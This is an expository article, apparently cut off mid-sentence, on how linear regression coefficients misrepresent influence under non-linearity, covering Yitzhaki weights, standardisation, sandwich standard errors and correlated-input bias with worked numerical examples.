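# Do linear regression coefficients show influence faithfully when the true relationship is non-linear?

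## What a regression coefficient measures and what counts as influence

Linear regression describes how one quantity, the output, varies with others, the inputs, using a weighted sum. The output is what the analyst wants to explain, such as a patient's blood pressure, a judge's rating or an AI model's decision. The inputs are the quantities that explain it, also called predictors, regressors, cues, attributes or features. A fitted regression multiplies each input by a number, its coefficient, and adds up the products and a constant. Researchers in many fields read the coefficient as the input's influence, so a coefficient of 2 on years of experience means that each additional year adds two points to the output. That reading is exact when the output really is a weighted sum of the inputs. When an input's effect levels off, reverses or depends on another input, the regression still produces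 one coefficient per input, but it is harder to tell what that coefficient describes.

### The regression function and the best linear predictor

The regression function gives the true average output at each combination of input values, whatever its shape. With $Y$ for the output, $X$ for the inputs and $E$ for an average over the population,

$$\mu(x) = E[Y \mid X = x].$$

The textbook chapter *Linear regression* uses the example of waiting times at polling places, where $\mu(42{,}238)$ is the average wait at an income of exactly 42,238 dollars. Most data sets contain no case at that exact value, and adding more inputs increases the number of possible combinations of values, so analysts usually settle for something simpler.

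What they most often settle for is the best linear predictor, the linear function with the smallest average squared error over a given distribution of inputs. For one input, this means choosing $b_0$ and $b_1$ to minimise $E[(Y - b_0 - b_1X)^2]$, hence the name "least squares". Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$\beta_1 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}, \qquad \beta_0 = E[Y] - \beta_1 E[X].$$

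The covariance is the average product of the two quantities' deviations from their means, and the variance is the average squared deviation of the input. With several inputs the formula keeps its shape, except that an inverse matrix takes the place of the division:

$$\beta = \mathrm{Var}(X)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(X)$ now holds all the variances and covariances among the inputs.

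This derivation requires that the variances be finite and that no input be an exact linear combination of the others. It does not require $\mu$ to be linear, so Shalizi (2024), in *The Truth about Linear Regression*, calls the linear form "a choice, not a hypothesis". As the sample grows, the least-squares coefficients converge on those of the best linear predictor, however badly that predictor fits.

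*Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) splits the output into the linear prediction, the nonlinearity (the gap between the regression function and the line) and the noise (the scatter of individual cases around the regression function). The model is misspecified when the nonlinearity is not zero. Checking whether the total error correlates with the inputs cannot reveal this, because least squares makes that correlation zero whatever the true relationship is. The paper also shows that the coefficients depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the regression function is non-linear. Two studies of the same curve can therefore correctly report different coefficients if their inputs are distributed differently.

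In 2006, the statistician David Freedman doubted that applied researchers should care how precisely they estimate the wrong parameter. Buja and colleagues reply that the parameter is not wrong in itself and only lacks a useful interpretation. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) likewise openly treats every fitted regression as an approximation. The reply by Buja and colleagues is mathematically sound, but people reading a table of coefficients may have a different interpretation in mind.

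### Partialling out

Suppose a manager scores four job applicants by giving each one 10 points, plus 2 for each year of experience and 3 for each professional certificate.

| Applicant | Years | Certificates | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 17 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 22 |

The true relationship is linear, and least squares on both inputs recovers it. The variances are 1.25 for years and 0.5 for certificates, the covariance between them is 0.75, and their covariances with the rating are 4.75 and 3. From these figures, the matrix formula gives coefficients of exactly 2 for years and 3 for certificates. A regression on years alone gives 4.75/1.25 = 3.8, because applicants with more years also tend to have more certificates, so the slope for years includes some of the points due to certificates.

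The two-input regression separates years from certificates by using only the part of each applicant's experience that certificates do not linearly predict. These parts are the errors from a line that predicts years from certificates, and they are 0 for A, −0.5 for B, 0.5 for C and 0 for D. The coefficient on years is the slope of the rating on these errors. Because the errors for A and D are 0, their ratings do not affect the slope. The coefficient therefore comes from comparing C with B, who hold the same number of certificates and differ by one year, which gives 17 − 15 = 2.

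This procedure is called partialling out, and it rests on the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, named after papers of 1933 and 1963. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) traces the theorem to Yule in 1907 and classes it as pure linear algebra, which requires no assumption about how the data arose. The essential step is to remove the linear effect of the other inputs from the input of interest. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), removing their effect from the output as well does not change the coefficient. Removing it only from the output distorts the coefficient, and King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, complained that political scientists kept reinventing that procedure. For the four applicants, this mistake would mean removing the linear effect of certificates from the rating and regressing the remainder on unadjusted years. The resulting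 coefficient is 0.2, a tenth of the correct value.

The same steps give a coefficient of 3 on certificates, but no two applicants have the same number of years, so we can't compare two who differ only in certificates. The regression uses the straight line in place of that comparison, which works here because the true relationship is linear.

Hoaglin (2016), in *Regressions are commonly misinterpreted*, wants analysts to stop using the phrase "holding the other variables constant". He says a coefficient summarises how the output changes with one input after adjusting for simultaneous linear change in the other inputs, in the data at hand. He illustrates this with 22 foreign cars from a 1978 data set. When weight is the only input, its coefficient is 0.0022 gallons per 100 miles for each pound. Adding engine displacement to the regression reduces that coefficient to 0.0004. Heavy cars had large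 engines, so at any one displacement the data cover only a narrow range of weights. The phrase is still true of the fitted formula, where raising one input by a unit and leaving the rest unchanged changes the prediction by the coefficient. Hoaglin objects to applying it to the cars themselves.

### Five things people call influence

"Influence" may mean the effect of a small change in an input, the effect of a large change, an average of effects over cases, the share of the output's variance that the input accounts for, or a causal effect. In a linear model with independent inputs, the choice hardly matters because all of these can be calculated from one number, the coefficient. The table compares that case with the curve $1 + X + X^2$, where $X$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, an example from *Interpretation of Linear Regression Coefficients under Mean Model Miss-Specifications*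 (Brannath and Scharpenberg, 2014). The best linear predictor of this curve has a slope of 1.

| Meaning | Linear truth with slope β, independent inputs | Truth 1 + X + X² |
|---|---|---|
| Small change | β per unit, everywhere | −1 per unit at X = −1; 3 per unit at X = 1 |
| Large change | β times the size of the change | 0 from −1 to 0; 6 from 0 to 2 |
| Average slope | β, whatever the weights | 1, with all cases weighted equally |
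| Variance due to the input | β² times the input's variance | 3, where β² times the variance gives 1 |

Causal effect is not in the table because each of the four entries can be causal or merely descriptive, depending on whether the equation still holds when somebody sets the input.

In the right-hand column, the coefficient of 1 matches the equally weighted average slope. However, it has the wrong sign for a case at −1, is only a third of the true slope for a case at 1, and captures a third of the variance that the input produces. The coefficient matches this average partly because the input is normally distributed, though a coefficient is always some weighted average of slopes. Brannath and Scharpenberg propose a further interpretation, in which influence is the largest change in the population's mean output that a standardised change in the input's distribution can produce. For this curve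 it is the square root of 3, about 1.73, while the version that linear regression estimates is 1. The linear version never exceeds the full one, and the two are equal when the true relationship is linear. Under this interpretation, a small coefficient gives a lower bound on the influence but does not rule out a large one.

When inputs are correlated, their coefficients don't determine their shares of the output's variance, even if the relationship is perfectly linear. The applicants' ratings have a variance of 18.5. Years contribute 2² × 1.25 = 5 and certificates 3² × 0.5 = 4.5. The remaining 9 arises because the two inputs rise together, and the data give no basis for dividing it between them. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) defines an input's importance as the fraction by which the output's variance would be expected to fall if that input were fixed, a definition that goes back to a question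 Pearson asked in 1905. By that measure, certificates account for 97 per cent of the variance and years for all of it, because no two applicants have the same number of years. Grömping notes that the question of relative importance has one simple answer when inputs are uncorrelated, but that they seldom are in observational data.

Researchers who try to explain AI models have run into the same ambiguity. An attribution is a score that an explanation method assigns to an input as its share of, or effect on, an output. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) find no consensus on what makes an attribution correct. They examine methods that meet three common requirements. The scores must add up to the difference between the output and its value at a reference input; an input that never affects the output must score zero; and the scores for a weighted sum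 of models must be the same weighted sum of the models' scores. For a linear model, the only score that meets these requirements is the coefficient times the difference between the input and its reference value. For a smooth curved model, there is also a remainder that can differ between methods. Under mild further conditions, the model's curvature limits the size of this remainder.

### Why standardising does not settle the matter

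Coefficients are awkward to compare when they have different units, such as points per year and points per certificate. The usual remedy is to calculate standardised coefficients by multiplying each coefficient by the standard deviation of its input (the square root of the input's variance) and dividing by the standard deviation of the output. For the applicants, this gives 0.52 for years and 0.49 for certificates, which reverses the order of the original coefficients, 2 for years and 3 for certificates. Both orders are right, because one certificate changes the rating more than one year does, but these four applicants differ more in years than in certificates.

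A standardised coefficient thus depends on both the manager's rule and the make-up of the pool. King demonstrates this with three observations, with inputs of 2, 4 and 4 and outputs of 5, 5 and 6. The slope is 0.25 and the standardised slope is 0.50. Adding a fourth observation, with an input of 20 and an output of 9.5, does not change the slope, because the point lies exactly on the old line. But it raises the standardised slope to 0.98, because it increases the spread of the inputs.

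Standardised coefficients also do not give shares of variance. *High-dimensional regression and variable selection using CAR scores* (2010) notes that their squares do not add up to the explained variance when inputs are correlated. For the applicants they sum to 0.51, although the two inputs explain all of the variance. Standardising is only one way to put inputs in comparable units, and the reason for preferring it has to come from the question being asked. In another of King's examples, eating an apple a week saves 1.5 visits to the doctor a year and eating an orange a week saves 0.25. Apples have the larger effect per piece, but they cost 50 cents each and oranges cost 5 cents, so a dollar a week saves five visits a year if spent on oranges and three if spent on apples.

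### Data about the world and systems that answer queries

An explanation is faithful for a given kind of change to the inputs if it correctly predicts how the output responds to that change. In the applicant example, suppose that each year of work leads to 0.6 more certificates on average, which is the slope in the table. Adding a year to an application form and changing nothing else raises the rating by 2. Actually working another year raises it by 2 + 3 × 0.6 = 3.8, the coefficient from the regression on years alone. Each figure is faithful for one of these changes and misleading for the other. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) warn epidemiologists about the related mistake of interpreting all the coefficients from one regression as the same kind of causal effect.

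An analyst of observational data sees only the combinations of inputs that happened to occur, but usually wants to know what would happen if an input were changed. Shalizi says regression users confuse predicting the output for cases that already have a certain input value with predicting the output after giving cases that value. A survey of Pittsburgh's cars would probably find that often-polished cars reach higher speeds, but polishing a car doesn't make it faster. This is an example of confounding, in which something left out of the regression is related to the input and also affects the output. Confounding can occur even when the true relationship is linear. In one of Shalizi's simulations, the output is $X + Z$ plus a little noise, so the effect of $X$ is always 1, but the regression leaves out $Z$. In a sample of 100, the coefficient on $X$ is 1.2 when the correlation between $X$ and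 $Z$ is 0.1, and 0.79 when it is −0.1.

Using the wrong functional form is a separate problem from confounding and needs a different fix. Given enough data, fitting a flexible curve instead of a line can remove misspecification, but it doesn't remove confounding, since the regression function of speed on polish would itself slope upwards. Assigning the inputs at random removes confounding, but a line still misfits a curved relationship. With data about the world, a coefficient therefore reflects the effect of an intervention faithfully only if neither problem distorts it.

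Much of the first problem goes away when the analyst studies a system that answers queries, such as a credit-scoring program, a language model or a person rating invented applicants. The analyst chooses the inputs and can draw them independently at random, which breaks their link with anything left out. A coefficient is faithful here if it predicts how the answer changes when a query is altered, and the analyst can check this by sending the altered query. Suppose a system computes $1 + X + X^2$, and an analyst draws queries around 0 and fits a coefficient of 1. Raising every query by 0.1 raises the average answer by 0.11, close to the 0.1 that the coefficient predicts. But raising a single query from −1 to −0.9 lowers its answer by 0.09. If the analyst had drawn normally distributed queries around −1 instead, the coefficient would have been −1.

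## How a straight line summarises one curved effect

The coefficients found above for the curve $1 + X + X^2$, 1 and −1, are both weighted averages of the curve's slopes. Yitzhaki (1996), in *On Using Linear Regressions in Welfare Economics*, showed that a regression on one input always produces such an average if the curve is smooth, and derived the weight each part of the curve receives.

### Yitzhaki's weights

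Let the input $X$ run from $a$ to $b$ with mean $m$, and let $\mu'(t)$ be the slope of the regression function at $t$. The height of the curve at $X$ is its height at $a$ plus everything it gains or loses on the way to $X$:

$$\mu(X) = \mu(a) + \int_a^b \mu'(t)\,1[X>t]\,dt.$$

The symbol $1[X>t]$ equals 1 when $X$ is above $t$ and 0 otherwise, so only the slopes below $X$ enter the sum. The covariance of $X$ and $Y$ equals the average of $(X-m)\,\mu(X)$. Substituting the integral removes the constant $\mu(a)$, because $X-m$ averages zero, and dividing by the variance of $X$ gives the coefficient:

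$$\beta_1 = \int_a^b \mu'(t)\,w(t)\,dt, \qquad w(t) = \frac{P(X>t)\,\big(E[X \mid X>t]-m\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

The weight at $t$ is the share of cases above $t$, times the amount by which their mean exceeds the overall mean $m$, divided by the variance. It is never negative, because the cases above any point have a mean of at least $m$. It is zero at the bottom of the range, where all the cases are above $t$ and their mean is $m$, and at the top, where no cases remain. Raising $t$ towards $m$ drops below-average cases from the group above $t$, which increases the weight. Raising it beyond $m$ drops above-average cases and reduces the weight, so the weight peaks at $m$. Heckman and Pinto (2022), in *Revised Yitzhaki*, check that the weights add up to 1 by applying the formula to a straight line, whose slope is the same everywhere.

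The coefficient therefore always lies between the lowest and highest slopes on the curve. If the curve never slopes downward within the range of the data, the coefficient cannot be negative.

The weights also depend only on the input. *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World* (2024) uses this to study how economies respond to shocks. Coefficients for different outputs on the same shock are comparable because they average slopes with the same weights. A researcher can also calculate the weights to see whether large or small shocks dominate. Kunievsky (2025), in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*, extends the formula to several inputs, but this requires a further condition on how the inputs are related.

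Take an input spread evenly from 0 to 1, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/12. The share of cases above $t$ is $1-t$, and their mean exceeds 1/2 by $t/2$. The weight is therefore $12 \times (1-t) \times t/2 = 6t(1-t)$. The middle half of the cases carries 69 per cent of the weight, and the lowest and highest tenths together carry less than 6 per cent. The curve $x^2$ has slope $2t$, so its coefficient is

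$$\int_0^1 2t \cdot 6t(1-t)\,dt = 12\left(\tfrac13-\tfrac14\right) = 1.$$

Weighting all cases equally would also give 1, because the regression's weights are symmetric and the slope rises at a steady rate. For the curve $x^3$, the equally weighted average slope is also 1, but the coefficient is 0.9, because the regression gives little weight to the steep stretch near the top of the range.

With a normally distributed input, the weighted and equally weighted average slopes are equal for every smooth curve, because the weights match the distribution of the cases. Preminger and Shalit (2002), in *Normality Is a Necessary and Sufficient Condition for OLS*, prove that no other distribution has this property. With skewed inputs, the two averages can differ greatly. For example, an exponential distribution with mean 1 has many small values and a long upper tail. The top tenth of cases carries a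 third of the weight, and a straight line fitted to $x^2$ has a coefficient of 4, twice the equally weighted average slope.

Yitzhaki was concerned with income, which is skewed in this way. Economists estimate how much of an extra dollar people would spend on a good by regressing their spending on that good against their income. The estimate depends heavily on the slopes among high-income groups, so it is less suitable for judging how a policy affects everyone's welfare.

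Long tails on both sides have a similar effect. In *Estimating Beta*, Shalit and Yitzhaki (2002) examined beta, the coefficient from regressing a share's return on the market's return. They used about 2,500 daily returns from 1984 to 1993, including the 1987 crash. The tenth of days with the lowest market returns and the tenth with the highest together carried half the weight in the estimate, where a normal distribution would have given them a fifth. Leaving out the market's four best and four worst days moved the betas of 7 of the 30 Dow Jones firms by more than four standard errors. Noise on those days could explain some of this, but Shalit and Yitzhaki also take it as a hint that the true relationship may be curved. If it were a straight line, changing the weights would make no systematic difference.

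### The same curve in different data

For an input spread evenly from $a$ to $b$, the weights are symmetric around the midpoint. The slope of $x^2$ rises at a constant rate, so its weighted average is the slope at the midpoint, which is $2 \times (a+b)/2 = a+b$. All the coefficients in this table therefore come from the same curve.

| Inputs spread evenly over | Coefficient for $x^2$ | Slopes of the curve in that range |
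|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 1 to 2 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| −1 to 1 | 0 | −2 to 2 |
| −2 to 1 | −1 | −4 to 2 |

When the input ranges from 1 to 2, the coefficient at least has the right sign for every case. From −1 to 1, it is zero even though the input completely determines the output. From −2 to 1, the sign is right for two thirds of the cases and wrong for the rest. Buja and colleagues use the same curve to argue that a line can still indicate the overall direction of a relationship. If all the inputs are positive, the direction is positive, and if their mean is also large compared with their spread, the line is an excellent approximation. Someone who sees only the coefficient can't tell which row of the table applies, so analysts need to report the range and shape of the input's distribution with it.

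*Assumption Lean Regression* describes how this could mislead researchers studying pay. Suppose that the same curve links education to income for men and women in some industry, but the two groups have different levels of education. For example, let income follow the square of an education score, with women's scores spread over 0 to 1 and men's over 1 to 2. Separate regressions give coefficients of 1 for women and 3 for men, and an analyst would probably conclude that education raises men's pay three times as much. Adding an interaction between sex and education to a joint regression would reproduce the mistake, because the extra term reflects the difference in education levels. Randomised trials do not prevent the problem. If researchers test the same education subsidy in two places where people start from different levels of schooling, its apparent effect can differ even though the same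 curve links schooling to income in both.

### A threshold

Suppose the manager who rates job applicants now gives 10 extra points to anyone with more than five years of experience and otherwise ignores experience. The applicants' experience is spread evenly from 0 to 10 years. The slope is zero on both sides of the threshold and undefined at it, so Yitzhaki's formula has no non-zero slopes to average. *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World* therefore requires a form of continuity that rules out jumps.

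The regression still produces a coefficient, which by the same derivation equals the height of the jump times the weight at the threshold. On a range of 0 to 10 years, the weight at 5 is 0.15, so the coefficient is 1.5 points per year. No applicant gains points at that rate, because a third year of experience adds nothing and passing five years adds all 10 points at once.

The coefficient also differs from the average effect of an extra year. If every applicant had one more year, the tenth of the pool with between four and five years would cross the threshold, and the average rating would rise by 1 point rather than 1.5. Moving the threshold to nine years leaves that average effect at 1 point but lowers the coefficient to 0.54, because the jump now falls where the weights are small. A reader who compared the two regressions would think experience had lost most of its influence, although the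 bonus is the same size and an extra year takes the same share of applicants past the threshold.

### Competing readings of the coefficient

One reading treats the coefficient only as part of the best linear predictor. Buja and colleagues built on White's *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions* (1980). *Assumption Lean Regression* gives practical reasons for accepting an approximation. Analysts who keep revising a model until it fits invalidate the statistical tests they run afterwards, and sometimes a theory or a conventional unit of measurement dictates the linear form.

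This reading is true by definition, but the gap between the line and the curve at any particular input value does not shrink as the sample grows. It averages out only over new cases from the same population. On −1 to 1, the best linear approximation to $x^2$ is a flat line at 1/3. That is the right answer for someone who must predict with a line, but it doesn't show what happens when the input changes.

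A more concrete reading uses slopes between pairs of cases. Heckman (2023), in *Theil Interpretation of Regression*, presents a formula from 1950 in which the coefficient is an average over all pairs:

$$\hat\beta_1 = \frac{\sum_{i<j} (x_i-x_j)^2\, b_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} (x_i-x_j)^2}, \qquad b_{ij} = \frac{y_i-y_j}{x_i-x_j}.$$

Buja and colleagues mention a still older source, an article that Jacobi wrote in Latin in 1841. Three points on $x^2$ with inputs 0, 1 and 3 have outputs 0, 1 and 9. The pairwise slopes are 1 (from 0 to 1), 4 (from 1 to 3) and 3 (from 0 to 3), and the squared distances between inputs are 1, 4 and 9. Weighting the slopes by squared distance gives a coefficient of $(1 + 16 + 27)/14$, about 3.14, with 9/14 of the weight on the outermost pair. The slope of that pair is an average of the two neighbouring slopes, one third of 1 plus two thirds of 4. Dividing the pair's weight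 in those proportions gives the neighbouring slopes total weights of 4/14 and 10/14, which is the sample version of Yitzhaki's result.

The pairwise reading also covers the manager's threshold, because it does not require a smooth curve. The slope is zero between applicants on the same side of five years and positive between applicants on opposite sides. The reading also describes comparisons that exist in the data. Buja and colleagues apply it to 505 census tracts in Los Angeles, where the coefficient of homelessness on vacant property is 4.6. They interpret this to mean that, after linear adjustment for the other inputs, a tract with one percentage point more vacant property than another has on average between four and five more homeless people. Their wording omits that the average is weighted, with distant pairs counting most.

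Panjwani (2024), in *A Note on the Semantics of Linear Regression*, finds averages of this kind unsatisfying because researchers want a coefficient to represent a particular rate of change. Panjwani proposes that it does, because the fitted line always crosses the curve at least twice. The line is therefore a secant of the curve, and the coefficient is the exact rate of change between the two points where they cross.

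The least-squares line must cross a continuous curve at least twice. Let $L(X)$ be the curve minus the line. Least squares makes $L$ average to zero and makes it uncorrelated with $X$. If the line and the curve never crossed, $L$ would never change sign, so it could not average to zero. If they crossed exactly once, at $x^*$, $L$ would have opposite signs on either side of $x^*$. Then $(X-x^*)\,L(X)$ would have the same sign on both sides and could not average to zero. But its average is $E[X\,L(X)] - x^*E[L(X)]$, and both terms are zero. Panjwani proves the result differently, by showing that tilting the line around a single crossing would reduce the squared error. Other linear approximations lack this property. The Newtonian formula for momentum, for example, approximates the relativistic one at low speeds but meets it only at speed zero.

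The argument doesn't show where the line crosses the curve. For $x^2$ on 0 to 1, the fitted line is $x - 1/6$, which crosses the curve at about 0.21 and 0.79. Changing an input from 0.21 to 0.79 raises the output by exactly the amount the coefficient predicts. An analyst would have to know the curve to find those two values, and would then have no need for the line. Panjwani accepts that the crossing points remain unknown and regards the theorem's value as mainly philosophical.

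Being the slope of some secant is also a weak property. On −1 to 1, every number between −2 and 2 is the slope of a line through two points of $x^2$, so this does little to explain why the regression returns 0. Yitzhaki's weights do explain it, and an analyst can calculate them from the inputs alone. For questions about influence, the weighted average of slopes therefore seems the most useful reading of the coefficient, at least where the curve has no jumps. An analyst who dislikes these weights can try to estimate an average slope with different ones.

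### Sampling variation that comes from the inputs

Curvature also affects how precisely a sample determines the coefficient. Suppose the output is exactly $x^2$, with no noise. A sample with inputs 0, 0.2 and 0.4 gives a coefficient of 0.4, while one with inputs 0.6, 0.8 and 1 gives 1.6. If the true relationship were a straight line, both samples would recover it exactly. Buja and colleagues call this a "conspiracy" between non-linearity and random inputs, because neither produces the variation between samples without the other.

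The textbook standard error, the usual measure of how much a coefficient would vary from sample to sample, comes from a theory that treats the inputs as fixed and the line as correct. In practice it counts the gaps between curve and line as if they were noise of equal strength everywhere. With $\delta$ for the distance between a case's output and the line, and $N$ for the number of cases, the squared standard error in large samples is

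$$\frac{E[\delta^2]}{N\,\mathrm{Var}(X)} \;\text{(textbook)}, \qquad \frac{E[\delta^2 (X-m)^2]}{N\,\mathrm{Var}(X)^2} \;\text{(sandwich)}.$$

The second formula is called the sandwich because its matrix form places one matrix between two copies of another. It gives more weight to errors far from the mean of the input, where they can tilt the line more. The two formulas agree when the size of the errors is unrelated to that distance. Statisticians know the sandwich mainly as a remedy for noise of varying strength, but Buja and colleagues stress that White also proved it correct, in large samples, when the regression function is curved.

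For the curve $1 + X + X^2$ with a standard normal input and no noise, the fitted line is $2 + X$ and the error is $X^2 - 1$, which is largest in the tails. With 100 cases, the textbook standard error of the slope is about 0.14 and the sandwich standard error is about 0.32, so the textbook figure is less than half the real uncertainty. When the largest errors lie near the mean of the input, the textbook figure is too large. Buja and colleagues show that it can be wrong by any factor in either direction, but they expect it to be too small more often, because curves tend to depart from a line most at the extremes.

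The correction can change a study's conclusions. In the Los Angeles data, the standard error for the share of industrial property rises from 0.32 to 0.59, so the coefficient is only 1.5 standard errors above zero instead of 2.8, below the usual cut-off of about 2. For median income, the standard error falls from 0.19 to 0.11. *Assumption Lean Regression* reports a case similar to the industrial property one, from a count regression fitted to 10,000 arrested offenders. Offenders who were older at their first charge appeared to face more charges at their latest arrest, the opposite of what the researchers would have expected. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no association, was 0.001 with the conventional formula and 0.19 with the sandwich.

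Resampling whole cases, so that inputs and outputs vary together, gives nearly the same standard errors as the sandwich formula, and both methods need reasonably large samples. The sandwich is less efficient than the textbook formula when the line is correct. Extreme observations can also distort it badly, because it depends on fourth powers of the data, while the textbook formula depends on squares. When Buja and colleagues transformed the Los Angeles inputs so that each was spread roughly evenly over a fixed range, the sandwich and textbook standard errors became almost identical, but the transformation also changed what the coefficients mean.

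The sandwich estimator changes only the margin of error, not the coefficient. For $1 + X + X^2$, it correctly widens the interval around the coefficient of 1, but that interval still applies only to the distribution the inputs came from.

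## How correlated inputs pass influence to the wrong coefficient

Suppose an input $X$ has a standard normal distribution, a second input is $T = X^2 + \nu$, where $\nu$ is independent noise with variance 1, and the output is $Y = X^2$. $X$ might be how far the temperature is above or below a comfortable level, $T$ the electricity an office uses for heating and cooling, and $Y$ the discomfort of its staff on the way to work. Heat and cold raise both electricity use and discomfort, but electricity use has no effect on discomfort. Yet a linear regression of $Y$ on both inputs gives $T$ a coefficient of 2/3 and $X$, the only cause, a coefficient of zero.

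The average of $X^3$ is zero, so $X$ is uncorrelated with both $T$ and $Y$, and each coefficient is the same as in a regression on that input alone. The variance of $X^2$ is 2, so $T$ has a variance of 3 and a covariance of 2 with $Y$, and its coefficient is 2/3. More data would only make this estimate more precise. The regression also explains two thirds of the output's variance, so the fit shows little sign of the problem.

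The coefficient of zero for $X$ is an average of slopes that cancel, as it was for $x^2$ on the range −1 to 1. The coefficient of 2/3 for $T$ cannot be an average of slopes, because changing $T$ at any fixed $X$ does not change $Y$, so every slope in $T$ is zero. With one input and a smooth curve, the coefficient always lies between the lowest and highest slopes, but with several inputs it may fall outside that range.

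### Kunievsky's decomposition

Partialling out shows where the 2/3 comes from. Removing the linear effect of $X$ from $T$ leaves a remainder with two parts. One is the variation in $T$ that $X$ cannot predict at all. The other, $\Delta(X)$, is the gap between the true average of $T$ at each $X$ and the best straight line through those averages, so it is variation that $X$ does predict, but not linearly. Kunievsky shows that the coefficient splits accordingly:

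$$\beta_T = \frac{V}{V+D}\,\bar{s} \;+\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,\Delta(X))}{V+D}.$$

Here $V$ is the average variance of $T$ among cases with the same $X$, and $D$ is the variance of $\Delta(X)$. The term $\bar{s}$ is an average slope in $T$ with $X$ held fixed. It uses Yitzhaki's weights within each group of cases that share a value of $X$, and gives more weight to groups in which $T$ varies more.

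The first term is the average slope that readers want from a coefficient, shrunk by the factor $V/(V+D)$. Kunievsky compares this shrinkage to the effect of measurement error in an input. The second term is a bias that appears when the non-linearly predictable part of $T$ is correlated with the output.

In the worked example, the best line for predicting $T$ from $X$ is flat at 1, so $\Delta(X) = X^2 - 1$ and $D = 2$. The unpredictable part of $T$ is the noise, so $V = 1$. The first term is 0 because the average slope is zero. The second is 2/3 because the covariance of $Y$ with $\Delta(X)$ is 2. The coefficient is therefore 2/3, all of it bias.

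If the output were $T$ itself, the same formula would give the right answer. The true slope of 1 would shrink to 1/3, and the bias of 2/3 would bring it back to 1. Shrinkage and bias offset each other in this way whenever the output is linear in both inputs.

The formula also explains the coefficient on $X$ if we swap the two inputs. At any given $T$, $X$ is as likely to be positive as negative, so its average is zero. A flat line fits that average exactly and leaves no curved remainder. The coefficient on $X$ is therefore an average of slopes, even though the coefficient on $T$ in the same regression is not.

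Kunievsky's simulations show how large the two terms can become. In each, $X$ is spread evenly from 0 to 5, $T$ is a function of $X$ plus standard normal noise, and $Y$ is a function of the inputs plus standard normal noise. Each of 300 runs draws a million data points and regresses $Y$ on $T$ and $X$. The table lists two of the simulations beside the worked example.

| Average of $T$ given $X$ | Average of $Y$ given both | Average slope in $T$ | Shrunken slope | Bias | Coefficient on $T$ |
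|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X^2$ (worked case) | $X^2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| $e^X$ | $T + e^X$ | 1 | 0.003 | 1.994 | 1.997 |
| $\sin X$ | $\sin^2 X + X^2$ | 0 | 0 | −0.512 | −0.512 |

In the second row, $T$ has a constant effect of 1, but its regression coefficient is twice that. The exponential curve is so far from linear that $D$ is about 352 while $V$ is 1. Nearly everything that remains of $T$ after the linear adjustment is therefore still a function of $X$, and the real effect of $T$ contributes only 0.003 to the coefficient. In the third row, $T$ has no effect, but its coefficient is about −0.5. The coefficient varied so little between runs (standard deviation 0.0018) that a significance test would have found this false effect significant.

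This is omitted-variable bias, a familiar problem in econometrics. According to the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), leaving a variable out of a regression shifts an included input's coefficient by the product of two numbers: the coefficient the omitted variable would have had, and the included input's coefficient in a regression that predicts the omitted variable from the included inputs. The regression in the second row of the table includes $X$ but omits $e^X$, which $X$ completely determines. If included, $e^X$ would have had a coefficient of 1, and $T$ has a coefficient of 0.997 in a regression that predicts $e^X$ from $T$ and $X$. Omitting $e^X$ therefore shifts $T$'s coefficient by 0.997, from 1 to 1.997.

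### Why adding a control may not control for it

Researchers usually add inputs such as $X$ as controls, to compare cases that differ in $T$ but are alike in $X$. Linear adjustment achieves this if the average of $T$ is a linear function of $X$. What remains of $T$ after subtracting its linear fit on $X$ then averages zero at every value of $X$, so it is uncorrelated with every function of $X$, including curved ones. If the average of $T$ is not linear in $X$, the average of this remainder varies with $X$, and the coefficient on $T$ can include some of $X$'s influence.

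The shape of the relation among the inputs therefore matters more than one might expect. Suppose $T$ is again $X^2$ plus noise, but the output is $T^2$, which depends on $X$ only through $T$. Among cases with the same $X$, the average slope in $T$ is 2. The regression's coefficient on $T$ is 14/3 because it also reflects comparisons between cases with different values of $X$, and when $X$ is extreme, $T$ tends to be high, where the curve is steep. Kunievsky concludes that researchers choosing controls should look first at how the controls relate to the input of interest and only then at how they relate to the output. Brannath and Scharpenberg reached a similar condition in 2014. Their linear measure of an input's influence after adjustment is free of confounding if and only if the average of that input, given the other inputs, is linear in them.

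Kunievsky's example from social science concerns the effect of parents' income on their children's schooling, controlling for parents' own schooling. Average income rises roughly exponentially with schooling, so a straight line underestimates the income of highly educated parents, and they appear to have unusually high incomes for their education. Their children also tend to stay in school longer, for reasons that may have nothing to do with money, and the regression counts some of this as an effect of income. Suppose an analyst instead estimates the effect of parents' schooling, controlling for income. Schooling levels off as income rises, so a straight line overestimates the schooling of rich parents. If the benefit of income to children grows faster at high incomes, the coefficient on parents' schooling is probably too low, which again makes income look more important relative to parents'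 schooling.

Transforming an input also changes how it relates to the other inputs. Income and the logarithm of income cannot both be linear in the same measure of schooling, unless schooling hardly predicts either. An analyst who runs the regression with each version of income and the same controls will probably get a biased coefficient from at least one.

The more controls a regression includes, the more relations have to be linear. Achen (2005), in *Let's Put Garbage-Can Regressions and Garbage-Can Probits Where They Belong*, criticized the belief of many social scientists that putting long lists of variables into a regression controls for them. Modelling the relation among the inputs directly can remove the bias, but the analyst has to know that this relation needs modelling.

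### Suppressor variables

Correlated inputs can also produce a surprising coefficient when the linear model is exactly right. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, reprinted a textbook example that predicts a judge's rating from two inputs. The rating correlates 0.400 with the first input and 0.000 with the second, and the inputs correlate 0.707 with each other. The standardised coefficients are 0.800 and −0.566, so the second input gets a large negative weight even though it is uncorrelated with the rating.

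For two inputs, the standardised coefficient on the second is

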